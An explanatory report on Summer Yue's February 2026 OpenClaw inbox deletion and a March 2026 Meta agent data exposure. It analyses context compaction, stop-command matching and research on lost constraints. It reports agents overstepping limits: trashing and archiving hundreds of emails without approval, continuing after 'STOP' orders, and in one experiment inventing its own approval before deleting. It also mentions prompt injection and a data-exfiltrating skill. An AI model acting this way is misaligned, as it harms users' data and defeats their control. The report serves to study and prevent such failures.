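# Summer Yue's OpenClaw inbox deletion and Meta's March 2026 Sev 1 data exposure

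## AI agents at Meta in early 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw had trashed and archived hundreds of her emails after she told it to wait for her approval. In March an internal Meta AI agent posted wrong technical advice on a company forum. An employee followed the advice, and unauthorized staff could access company and user data for about two hours.

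Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Yue works in that field, which is largely why a mishap in one person's mailbox became news.

### Agents and the context window

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot delete an email or post on a forum on its own. An AI agent connects the model to software tools, so the model's text can trigger such actions.

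An AI agent works in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that deletes messages. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the IDs of the messages to delete. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call or when something outside the model stops the software.

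Unlike a chatbot, which explains how to tidy a mailbox and leaves the work to the user, an agent may tidy the mailbox itself, making dozens of tool calls that nobody looks at. Whether a person sees a step before it happens depends on how the software handles tool calls and on what the user has told the model.

The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The window has to hold everything the model needs for the next step: the request, any standing rules, the tool descriptions, and the earlier tool calls and their results. The model has no other memory of the task, so a rule that drops out of the window stops affecting the output unless the software puts it back.

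If an email with its headers takes 500 tokens, 400 emails fill a 200,000-token context window. When a long session nears the limit, agent software commonly replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary. Developers call this compaction, and Yue later blamed it for the loss of her instruction.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January he was calling it Clawdbot. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, complained about the trademark, so he changed the name to Moltbot on January 27 and to OpenClaw three days later. By March 2 it had 247,000 stars (a rough measure of interest) on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. In mid-February, about a week before Yue's post, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation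 would look after the project.

The program runs on the user's computer, which in Yue's case was a Mac mini. The user sends it commands through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. OpenClaw usually passes the text to a language model hosted elsewhere, which may be Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and carries out the resulting tool calls on the user's computer. Outside developers can contribute "skills", which are folders of written instructions for the model on how to use particular tools.

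An agent like OpenClaw is of little use without broad permissions. According to the opening line of OpenClaw's website, quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), the product "clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar" and checks the user in for flights. Each of these tasks requires access to an account, and clearing an inbox requires permission to remove mail. With that permission, the agent acts with the user's authority, so a mail server will carry out a valid deletion request whether it comes from the user's click or a tool call.

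According to Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group said he had lost $450,000 through an OpenClaw agent. He had given the agent its own X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and it sent all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money in a reply.

Security researchers worried more about deliberate attacks. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, hoping the model will treat them as the user's own. Researchers at Cisco tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out of the user's machine without the user's knowledge. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not run a command line. Yue's account of the February deletion involves no attacker, and she had far more technical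 skill than the users the maintainer was warning.

Such tools kept spreading despite the dangers. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) described Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others as rushing to release agents that businesses would find easier to accept than OpenClaw. Their customers were letting agents send emails, move files and change live systems. Nick Durkin, chief technology officer of the software company Harness, told Axios that autonomy works only if it is clear who can act, what is allowed and how the company tracks the decisions. He added that most companies were "still figuring that part out."

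OpenClaw remains permissive. When version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026, The Register's reviewer noted that the sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, was still off by default.

### Summer Yue and her post

Yue works at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up in June 2025 to build the company's most advanced models. Its head is Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of Scale AI, a data-labelling firm in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake the same month.

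The press has given Yue's title in several forms. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* has "director of alignment" under the headline and "director of safety and alignment" in the text. Landymore used the second form. Ahmed put "superintelligence alignment and safety research" in quotation marks, which suggests that he was copying her wording or Meta's. In all of these versions, she is a director responsible for alignment.

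The title "head of AI safety" appears in Landymore's headline, and Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, used much the same phrase on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March. It implies that Yue ran AI safety for all of Meta, which none of the more exact titles supports. It is also uncertain whether she still holds the post, as there appears to be no report that she has left and no recent confirmation that she is still there.

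The incident is more awkward because Yue had led a group that studied how AI agents go wrong. She called it a "rookie mistake". According to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, a weaker source than the press reports, she worked at Google from 2018 to 2023, first on misinformation and spam at YouTube and then in its AI research groups. In November 2023 she joined Scale AI as vice president of research, where she also served as Wang's AI chief of staff and set up a lab to test the safety of language models. The lab found that the models' safety training did not carry over well when they ran as agents in a web browser. She moved to Meta in July 2025, shortly after Wang.

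### Warnings about OpenClaw

Wired reported in February that an unnamed Meta executive had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site that carried the same story, said one of his reasons was that the tool was unpredictable.

That is evidence of one manager's instruction to one team, but others who repeated it described a broader ban. Attack of the Fanboy reported in a headline that Meta had banned OpenClaw. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, listed Meta among the large companies that had banned the tool; the entry's summary was labeled as written by software. Landymore wrote that executives at Meta and elsewhere had banned employees from using OpenClaw on their work machines, which is closer to the original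 but still reads as a general rule.

The reported warning is not proof that Meta had a company-wide policy, though it may well have had one, since large firms seldom let staff install unvetted software that can read their files. The evidence is clearer at Massive, a smaller firm, where cofounder and chief executive Jason Grad warned employees under his own name on January 26 to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts.

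The February deletion also seems unlikely to have breached the executive's rule, which concerned work laptops. The OECD entry dates from February 16, so the warning came before Yue's post, but Landymore described the agent as Yue's personal OpenClaw, and according to IQ.wiki it was connected to her Gmail account.

### Meta's push for in-house agents

While that executive was warning his team off OpenClaw, the company was urging its staff to use other agents. The fullest account is a March report in the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* includes long passages from it.

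Zuckerberg reportedly wants everyone inside and outside Meta to have a personal agent eventually, and he started with himself. His agent, still in development, retrieved answers that he would otherwise have had to get through several layers of staff. Fortune's *What Mark Zuckerberg’s AI sidekick could teach CEOs* (2026) described this as part of his habit of throwing himself into whatever the company was promoting, citing the meetings he held in Meta's VR offices during its push into virtual reality, which he insisted people attend as avatars. Ticong (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta*, linked the project to wider changes in how Meta makes decisions and moves information.

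Two tools had caught on among employees. My Claw is a personal agent with access to its user's chat logs and work files. It can contact colleagues or their agents on the user's behalf. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, these agents run locally on employees' computers and can also access their email. Second Brain, which the Journal described as between a chatbot and an agent, indexes project documents and answers questions about them. A Meta employee built it on Claude, a competitor's model, and told colleagues it was "meant to be like an AI chief of staff."

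Meta was also using agents from Manus, a Singapore-based startup it had recently bought. Meta's internal message board had a group where employees' agents talked to each other, much like Moltbook, the social network for agents that Meta acquired the same month.

Meta encouraged staff to attend AI tutorials several times a week, join frequent hackathons and build their own AI tools. The Journal also reported that performance reviews now took the use of AI tools into account. Calcalist reported that Meta was only considering this, but the Journal is the better authority because it did the original reporting and had sources inside the company. If the Journal was right, an engineer at Meta who avoided agents in March 2026 risked a worse performance review.

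Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the beginning of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the output of the heaviest users of AI coding tools had risen 80 percent in a year. These are Meta's own figures, and they do not measure how much of the work was wrong or how often an agent did something its user had not asked for.

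The warning and the encouragement conflict less than they seem to. OpenClaw is outside software with skills written by strangers, and a company that installs it on a work laptop gives up some control over where its data goes. With an in-house tool, Meta can choose the model, limit the permissions and keep records of what the agent does. But an agent's unpredictability comes largely from its language model, and Meta's in-house agents also use one. My Claw's reported access to chats and work files is also similar to the access that made OpenClaw worrying.

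No account found so far names the agent involved in the March exposure, which The Information first reported under the headline "Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert". Meta described the agent as similar in nature to OpenClaw. My Claw would fit that description, but so might an agent from Manus or any of the tools that employees were building for themselves, and no evidence singles out one of them.

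## The February inbox deletion

Nearly everything known about the February deletion comes from Yue's post on X, her replies to questions about it, and the screenshots she shared of her chat with the agent. News reports drew on that thread, so a detail repeated in many of them still rests on her account alone. Neither a log of the agent's run nor a count of the emails it moved appears to be public.

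### The toy inbox and the real one

For some weeks Yue had let OpenClaw work on what she called her toy inbox, which held nothing important. It worked well there, and she came to trust the agent. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that she had told it during this period to suggest actions but not carry them out without permission, and that it had complied. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that on the day of the deletion, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts when she gave it another account.

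The inbox was Yue's real one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduced the post in which she gave the wording of her request. She asked the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". The better-known phrase "confirm before acting", from her first post, seems to be her shorthand for this instruction.

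Yue said she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find before the incident. OpenClaw keeps standing instructions in text files on the user's computer, and she was replying to someone on X who guessed that hers had encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. "Maybe I missed something," she wrote, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet." Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the reply. Most reports repeated her main explanation, that compaction had removed her instruction, as if it settled the matter, but she was less sure.

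### From the first message to the Mac mini

Yue was following the agent's work through WhatsApp on her phone. The screenshots show her messages between the commands the agent was running on the Mac mini. One command searched the Gmail inbox for up to 20 messages. Others included comments, which are notes in code that the computer skips. One comment described a "nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for messages already on a "keep list". It is unknown how the agent had drawn up that list.

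At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it" and another with "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

These comments were notes inside code, and none of them refers to anything Yue had written. Landymore printed them as the agent's answers to her, which makes the exchange read like an argument. They are good evidence that the agent was still clearing the inbox while she was trying to stop it, but not that the model had processed her orders and refused them.

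Yue gave up on the phone and ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". There she "killed all the processes on the host", shutting down the programs running on it, including the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she sprinted across her home, which is plausible, but she doesn't say in her quoted posts where the computer was.

Two outlets gave a different ending. Çıtak wrote that the agent eventually recognized its error, made itself a new rule and then stopped. TechBriefly (2026) also said it recognized the error after the emails were gone. This conflicts with Yue's later message to the agent, in which she wrote that she could not get it to stop until she killed the processes. Her version is more credible because she was there and the other has no stated source.

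### The apology

Yue must have restarted the agent, because she later questioned it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the exchange most fully. She reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act until she approved, and asked whether it remembered. The reply began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it. You're right to be upset." The agent then said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without first showing her a plan or getting her approval.

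The agent had also written a new rule into its memory file, a text file that OpenClaw keeps between sessions. The rule required it to show its plan and get explicit approval before carrying it out. The message ended with an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. Landymore worried that Yue, or another enthusiast in her place, might believe the promise.

The agent's reply, "Yes, I remember," is weak evidence of what was in its context window while it was deleting the emails. Yue's question contained the rule, and a model can produce a fluent admission from the question alone. Several reports nonetheless treated the reply as a confession. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*, for example, reported that the agent had acknowledged remembering the order and violating it anyway.

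### Sunday or Monday

Yue posted at 7:34 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time on Monday, February 23, 2026, which was 11:34 p.m. on Sunday in California, where Meta has its headquarters. Copies of her post therefore correctly show Monday's date, while Landymore correctly wrote that she made her admission on Sunday, and Gizmodo that she posted "over the weekend". The exact time comes from the post's ID number, which is in the link in Willison's *Quoting Summer Yue*. X includes the time of posting in each post's ID.

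The deletion happened before the post, but the screenshots show times without dates. If Yue was in California, 6 p.m. on Monday would have been after the post, so the deletion happened no later than Sunday, February 22. Sunday evening is most likely, because the agent's cutoff of February 15 was exactly a week earlier. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI systems, dates the incident February 23, which is probably just the date of the post.

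### How much mail the agent removed

The best available figure for the number of emails affected is "hundreds", which comes from the agent's apology. This is weak evidence, because a language model can misstate a number when describing its earlier actions. However, Yue could check the mailbox, and she published the apology without correcting the figure.

Çıtak and TechBriefly put the number of deleted messages at more than 200. Neither gave a source, nothing in the quoted posts and screenshots supports the figure, and their accounts of how the agent stopped conflict with Yue's. The figure may be a cautious reading of "hundreds" that was later treated as a count. IBTimes UK described thousands of messages vanishing as Yue watched, also without a source.

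The agent's plan spared everything from the latest week and everything on the keep list, so it would not have emptied Yue's inbox even if it had finished, and her messages suggest that she cut it short. The most widespread version of the story, however, is that the agent deleted the whole inbox. Gizmodo reported it in those words, as did Crawford in Barcelona. Yue's own joke about watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox" (a speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible) probably encouraged this version.

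By contrast, the AI Incident Database entry understates the deletion. It says the agent "attempted to delete" emails, which suggests that Yue stopped it before any were lost. But when she wrote to the agent that it had been deleting her emails, its reply put the number in the hundreds, so many had already gone from the inbox.

Yue may have been able to recover the emails removed from her inbox. The comment in the agent's code referred to trashing messages, and the apology mentioned trashing and archiving. In Gmail, an archived message leaves the inbox but stays in the account indefinitely, and the user can find it by searching or by opening the All Mail folder. A trashed message goes to a separate folder, and the user has 30 days to move it back, according to *How To Recover Deleted Emails*, a guide from Clean Email, a company that sells mailbox software. Yue knew what had happened within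 minutes. If the deletion took place on February 22, she had until about March 24 to recover the trashed messages.

Yue could therefore probably have recovered all the emails, unless something also emptied the trash, and there is no sign of that. Recovery might have been tedious, because someone would have had to pick out the archived emails from everything she had archived herself. She does not appear to have said publicly what she recovered or whether anything was permanently lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, uses the phrase "data loss", which goes further than the evidence.

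### Whose mail it was

The inbox was very probably Yue's personal one. Tom's Hardware described its contents as personal email, and the screenshots are consistent with this, since the commands were for Gmail and Yue called the computer "my Mac mini". IBTimes UK wrote that nearly all of her "professional correspondence" was erased, but it gave no evidence that the email was professional and may have inferred this from her job.

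There is also no evidence that a Meta system was involved. No report describes Yue using OpenClaw on a company machine or with company data, and none names the language model behind her agent. Her job at Meta is the only known link between the company and the February deletion.

### Yue's verdict and the public reaction

Michael Kove, a software developer, asked Yue on X whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she answered. "Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment." She said that "real inboxes hit different" and that she had grown overconfident because the routine had worked on the toy inbox for weeks.

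By March 5 her first post had close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed. Much of the response was scorn, mostly about her job. Gizmodo found it "not exactly reassuring" that someone responsible for keeping AI systems within their rules had made a beginner's mistake. The security journalist Brian Krebs, in Krebs on Security (2026), saw nothing wrong with "a little schadenfreude" and thought the episode suited a company whose motto had been to move fast and break things. Elon Musk posted a picture of someone handing a rifle to an ape, with a caption about people giving OpenClaw "root access to their entire life".

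OpenClaw needed only permission to change the mailbox to delete the emails. It did not need root access, which is full administrative control of a computer. IBTimes UK took Musk literally and wrongly called root access the technical core of the problem.

The more useful criticism was about how she had tested the agent. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) argued that she should have run the agent on a copy of the account, or at least made a backup. (Whether she had one is unknown.) One of them pointed out that although a failure on a test mailbox would have been informative, a pass meant little because language models behave so unevenly. If Yue was right about compaction, more testing on the toy inbox would not have revealed this failure, because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

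Others thought Yue had given the agent too much access. One Slashdot reader asked whether anyone would give a human assistant the password to their inbox, and another replied that executives do, since most assistants can delete their boss's mail. That is a fair point about offices, but Yue at first wanted only a list of suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access.

Some readers suspected a stunt. Slashdot commenters pointed to the attention such a post was bound to attract, and a commenter at Tom's Hardware brought up Steinberger's recent move to OpenAI, a rival of Meta. Nobody produced evidence of one. Public information cannot rule out a stunt, because no outsider has examined the mailbox, but it would mean that a director of alignment invented a story that made her look careless at her own specialty.

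Some people also sympathized with Yue. Tom's Hardware credited her for admitting her mistake, and Ahmed, who called the post honest, asked what hope there was for everyone else if a director at Meta's superintelligence lab had trouble with an agent. Several commenters made the same point about less technical users. Yue at least knew which machine the agent was running on and how to kill its processes, but she still had to get to the keyboard to do it.

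## Why the agent acted without approval and did not stop

The agent removed mail that Yue had told it to leave alone, and it kept going after she told it to stop. Compaction may explain how an instruction from earlier in a long session disappeared. It does not explain well why messages Yue had sent only a minute before failed, because OpenClaw leaves recent messages unchanged. Those messages probably failed because of how the software sorted incoming chat text.

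### How OpenClaw compacted a session

Yue's version and settings are unknown, so the best guide is OpenClaw's documentation from early 2026, which describes the standard behavior. According to OpenClaw's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)*, the timing was up to Pi, the agent software built into OpenClaw. After each successful turn, Pi checked whether

tokens in the session > context window − reserve.

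The reserve left room for the next prompt and the model's output. By default it was at least 20,000 tokens, so a session in a 200,000-token window was compacted once it passed 180,000. OpenClaw also compacted the session and tried again if the model returned an error because a request was too long.

OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) explains that a language model summarized the older part of the conversation and left recent messages intact. By default, OpenClaw kept about 20,000 tokens of recent messages. The older part included the user's own messages, so an instruction typed in the chat had no more protection than a newsletter the agent had read. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the original text remained on disk, but the model no longer received it.

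The standing instructions in OpenClaw's text files survived in full because they were never part of the conversation. These files include AGENTS.md for working rules and MEMORY.md for lasting facts and preferences. *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, by project maintainer VelvetShark, explains that the software reloads them from disk at every turn. A rule in AGENTS.md therefore survives any number of compactions, as long as the file is short enough that OpenClaw doesn't truncate it.

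OpenClaw also had a safeguard called the memory flush, which was on by default. Shortly before a session reached the compaction threshold, the software ran a silent turn that prompted the model to save important notes to disk. This could have preserved Yue's instruction, but only if the flush ran in time and the model included the instruction in its notes. VelvetShark warns that one large tool result can push a session past the threshold and trigger an overflow error, after which OpenClaw compacts without a flush. Even a saved instruction might not have helped, because the notes went into a daily log that the agent had to look up after compaction.

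### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the context window holds 200,000 tokens, the fixed prompt and standing files take up 10,000, and each email the agent reads adds 500. Yue's request was 19 words, or about 25 tokens. Not counting the agent's own output, the session reaches the 180,000-token threshold after about 340 emails.

OpenClaw now keeps the last 20,000 tokens, which hold the 40 most recent emails. It summarizes the other 150,000 tokens of conversation, which contain some 300 emails and Yue's request. The request makes up about one six-thousandth of that text. If the summary is 600 tokens long, the next request to the model contains about 30,600 tokens, which leaves the agent plenty of room to continue.

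The summary might state that the user wants the inbox cleaned up, that the agent has reviewed 300 messages, that mail from the bank and from family should stay, and that the next step is to continue with older mail. Almost all of that would be accurate, but the summary would have turned a request for suggestions into a clean-up job and left out the order to wait. Trashing mail would then be an obvious next step for a model with a working command to do it.

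The real session may have filled up at a different rate. One command in the screenshots listed up to 20 messages, and if such lists contained only senders and subject lines, it would take thousands of emails to fill the context window. But the agent's work on Yue's other accounts may already have filled part of it. If that work was in the same session, a summary could have listed archiving as the current task, and the agent could have carried that task over to the new inbox.

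### Whether rules survive compaction

Researchers have since tested this kind of failure. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment modeled on Yue's incident. The mailbox held 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens, mostly from the public archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It was told to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It had a working delete tool and no approval check.

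Once a session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using Pi's summarizing prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. In 47 sessions, the agent deleted nothing even though the rule was gone.

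*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule while the full history was in view. After the history was compacted, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of runs. The rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, but zero for GLM-5.1.

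Long sessions can make models less reliable even without compaction, so Chen tested whether the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full history, but broke it 60 percent of the time when it had a summary that omitted the rule. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. This is the clearest evidence that a missing rule can change what an agent does. However, Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and summaries kept the rules much more often when allowed more length.

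How often an agent breaks the rules also depends on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. No report names the model behind Yue's agent, so its chance of breaking the rules can't be estimated closely.

Stronger models also lose rules when they summarize. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted nearly two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, although the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

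Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints. The next summary after each constraint preserved it 81 percent of the time, far more often than in the inbox experiment. But summaries lost 37 percent of the instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6 percent of the requirements for what to build. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was the kind of instruction most likely to be lost.

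### How far compaction explains the deletion

Yue's diagnosis is plausible given these results, and it also fits the weeks of success on the much smaller toy inbox. Even when compaction happens, short sessions are safer. Wang and colleagues found that about 90 percent of constraints survived in one set of 10,000-token sessions, and that the share fell as sessions grew.

Yue's session transcript could probably show whether compaction was the cause. OpenClaw saved the original messages and every compaction summary in a file on the computer running the agent, and killing the agent's processes would not normally have deleted that file. Yue may have checked the file before she blamed compaction, but she did not say in her quoted posts how she knew.

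Her explanation is also incomplete. Even without the words "don't action until I tell you to", her request asked the agent only to suggest what it would archive or delete. The summary must also have lost or distorted that part of the request, or something else must have caused the agent to start trashing mail. Distortion is quite possible. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the summary dropped the rule and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

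A leftover instruction could also have contributed. Yue had removed "be proactive" lines from OpenClaw's files, but if she missed one, it could have remained in effect after compaction removed her order to wait. OpenClaw reloaded its standing files in full, while her order existed only in the chat.

A software fault is another possibility. VelvetShark reports that OpenClaw's developers fixed several compaction bugs in late February, and advises users to run version 2026.2.23 or later. There is no evidence that any of these bugs affected Yue, but OpenClaw may not have been working as documented when she used it.

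Finally, the agent could have broken a rule that was still in its context window. This was rare in the inbox experiment, where the summary preserved the rule in only two of the 30 sessions with deletions. Compaction is therefore the most likely reason the order to wait failed, though it probably does not fully explain why the agent began to delete.

The agent's later statement that it remembered the rule does not help decide between these explanations. The agent could have taken the rule from Yue's question or read her original message back from the transcript on disk, so even a true "Yes, I remember" would be compatible with compaction having removed the instruction earlier. The apology does not support Yue's diagnosis either. The agent wrote that it had violated the rule but did not mention losing it, and it could easily have written the same thing if the rule had been in its context all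 along.

### Written instructions and enforced approval

Yue's order to wait was a written instruction, so it could work only if the text was in the context window and the model followed it. With enforced approval, the software holds back an action until a person approves it. The mail then stays where it is even if the model loses, misreads or disregards the rule.

The new rule in the agent's memory file was an improvement because compaction cannot remove it. But it was still only text in a prompt, and as VelvetShark points out, prompts don't enforce rules.

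When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction in the inbox experiment, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eight emails eventually went to the trash.

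Chen had better results with a similar remedy. Software that restored the rule after every compaction reduced violations to zero, using about 47 tokens. The tasks may explain the difference. Chen's agents faced a single request that they could carry out or refuse, while the agents in the inbox experiment worked through hundreds of emails with a user urging them on. Yue's agent had a task much more like the inbox experiment, so a reminder alone might not have kept it from deleting her email.

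OpenClaw could already enforce some approvals in February. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) mention approval checks for shell commands, which are typed commands that an agent can use to run other programs. In one mode, any command not on an approved list needed the user's permission. Yue's agent trashed her mail through shell commands, so this check could have stopped it, but nothing suggests that she had turned it on.

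The approval check might not have been precise enough anyway. According to the release notes, its approved list matches programs. The agent searched the mailbox with a program called gog. If it also used gog to trash the mail, a user who had approved the program for searching would have approved it for trashing too. A useful approval check for email has to distinguish between reading a message and removing it.

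### What happened to a message sent during a run

Yue was typing into the same WhatsApp chat she used to give the agent work. By default, OpenClaw treated what she typed there as text for the model. If the agent was busy, the software had to determine how to handle that text.

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, in its October 2026 form, lists four settings for this:

| Setting | Effect of a new message while the agent is working |
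|---|---|
| Steer | The message goes to the model at its next step |
| Followup | The message waits until the current run ends |
| Collect | Several waiting messages go to the model together after the run ends |
| Interrupt | The software ends the current run and starts a new one |

Steer is now the default, but it may not have been in February, and Yue's setting is unknown. She was almost certainly not using interrupt, because in that mode even her first message, which asked what was going on, should have ended the run.

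If Yue's orders were waiting in a queue, the model would not have received them until it had finished deleting, so the agent would not have been ignoring her. The screenshots are consistent with this.

If OpenClaw was steering Yue's messages into the run, the model should have received them between steps. It might have received them and ignored them, or they might not have reached it yet because a long command was still running. If the agent's comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" described a loop inside a single command, the computer could have kept trashing batches of mail without calling the model again, and her messages would have had no effect until the loop ended.

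### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not stop OpenClaw

Users could end an OpenClaw run without relying on the model to stop. If a user sent "/stop" or one of a few ordinary words, the software treated it as a command, ended the current run and cleared any messages waiting behind it.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change, shows both the old list of stop commands and its replacement. The old list had only six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Capitalization did not matter, but the message had to consist of that one word. OpenClaw treated anything longer as ordinary chat text.

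The change added 14 stop phrases and made the software ignore punctuation at the end, so that "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" would also work. The list still did not include "do not do that", and one of the tests checked that this phrase would not stop a run. According to OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.2.24, an exact "do not do that" now counted as a stop command, and the list also covered several other languages.

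Yue's four messages, as Willison reproduced them from the screenshots, compare with the lists as follows:

| Time | Yue's message | Old list | Version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | Asked what was going on | No match | No match |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No match | Stops the run |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Stops the run |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Stops the run |

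Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone, and nothing she tried from it worked. Under the old rules, none of her messages was a stop command. She had added the program's name to "STOP", so the program treated the message as ordinary chat. If her installation worked as the code indicates, "STOP" by itself would have ended the run.

The developers' decision to require an exact match is understandable, because a user who writes "stop sending me summaries on weekends" wants the agent to change its behavior, not end the run. But users had to know the right words in advance, and someone watching her mail disappear is unlikely to look them up. A longer list reduces the problem but still omits a natural message such as "stop deleting my emails."

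The code change is very likely connected to Yue's case, although neither it nor the release notes mention her. The strongest evidence is in the tests for the new code, which include all three of her orders, among them the unusual "stop don't do anything" and an all-capitals "STOP OPENCLAW", so the developers had very probably seen her screenshots. The timing also fits. The version number corresponds to February 24, one or two days after her post, depending on the time zone, and the Openclaw Newsletter, a community publication, listed both the release and her story in its February 25 issue.

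A stop command might not have ended everything at once. The October 2026 documentation gives a separate instruction for killing background processes the agent has started. If Yue's agent had launched its clean-up in the background, that process might have kept moving mail to the trash after the run ended. She avoided this problem by killing all the processes on the Mac mini.

### What OpenClaw has changed since

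The October 2026 documentation still lists all three of Yue's orders as stop phrases. The list has added "halt" and dropped "wait", one of the original six words.

OpenClaw has also changed how it writes summaries. When a session is too long to summarize in full, the software now selects a sample that includes older messages from the user, which makes an instruction like Yue's more likely to reach the model that writes the summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings*, safeguard mode then checks the summary for structure, open requests and exact identifiers such as file names. If the summary fails, the model tries again. If it keeps failing, OpenClaw uses the best version and warns the user that older details or requests may be missing.

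The warning is an improvement, because Yue apparently had no sign that her instruction was gone until the agent began to act. But the checks do not specifically cover prohibitions, so a summary could pass them all and still omit an order not to delete anything. OpenClaw can also repeat chosen sections of AGENTS.md after a compaction, but users have to turn that on.

Plug-ins offer other ways to preserve instructions. MyClaw, a newsletter about OpenClaw, reported that Steinberger said a plug-in called Lossless-Claw could help reduce forgetting after compaction. His team wanted to test it further before making its behavior the default. As of October, OpenClaw still used a model-written summary by default.

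A plug-in can also add text to the prompt before the model receives it, so it could repeat a user's rules every time. Wang and colleagues tested a related design in which a small second model read each message from the user, noted any lasting constraints, and kept them in a separate list that the software attached to every summary. More than 90 percent of the constraints survived in each of three kinds of session, compared with 12 percent or fewer in the summaries alone. Written instructions are much more likely to survive this way, but a model can still fail to follow them.

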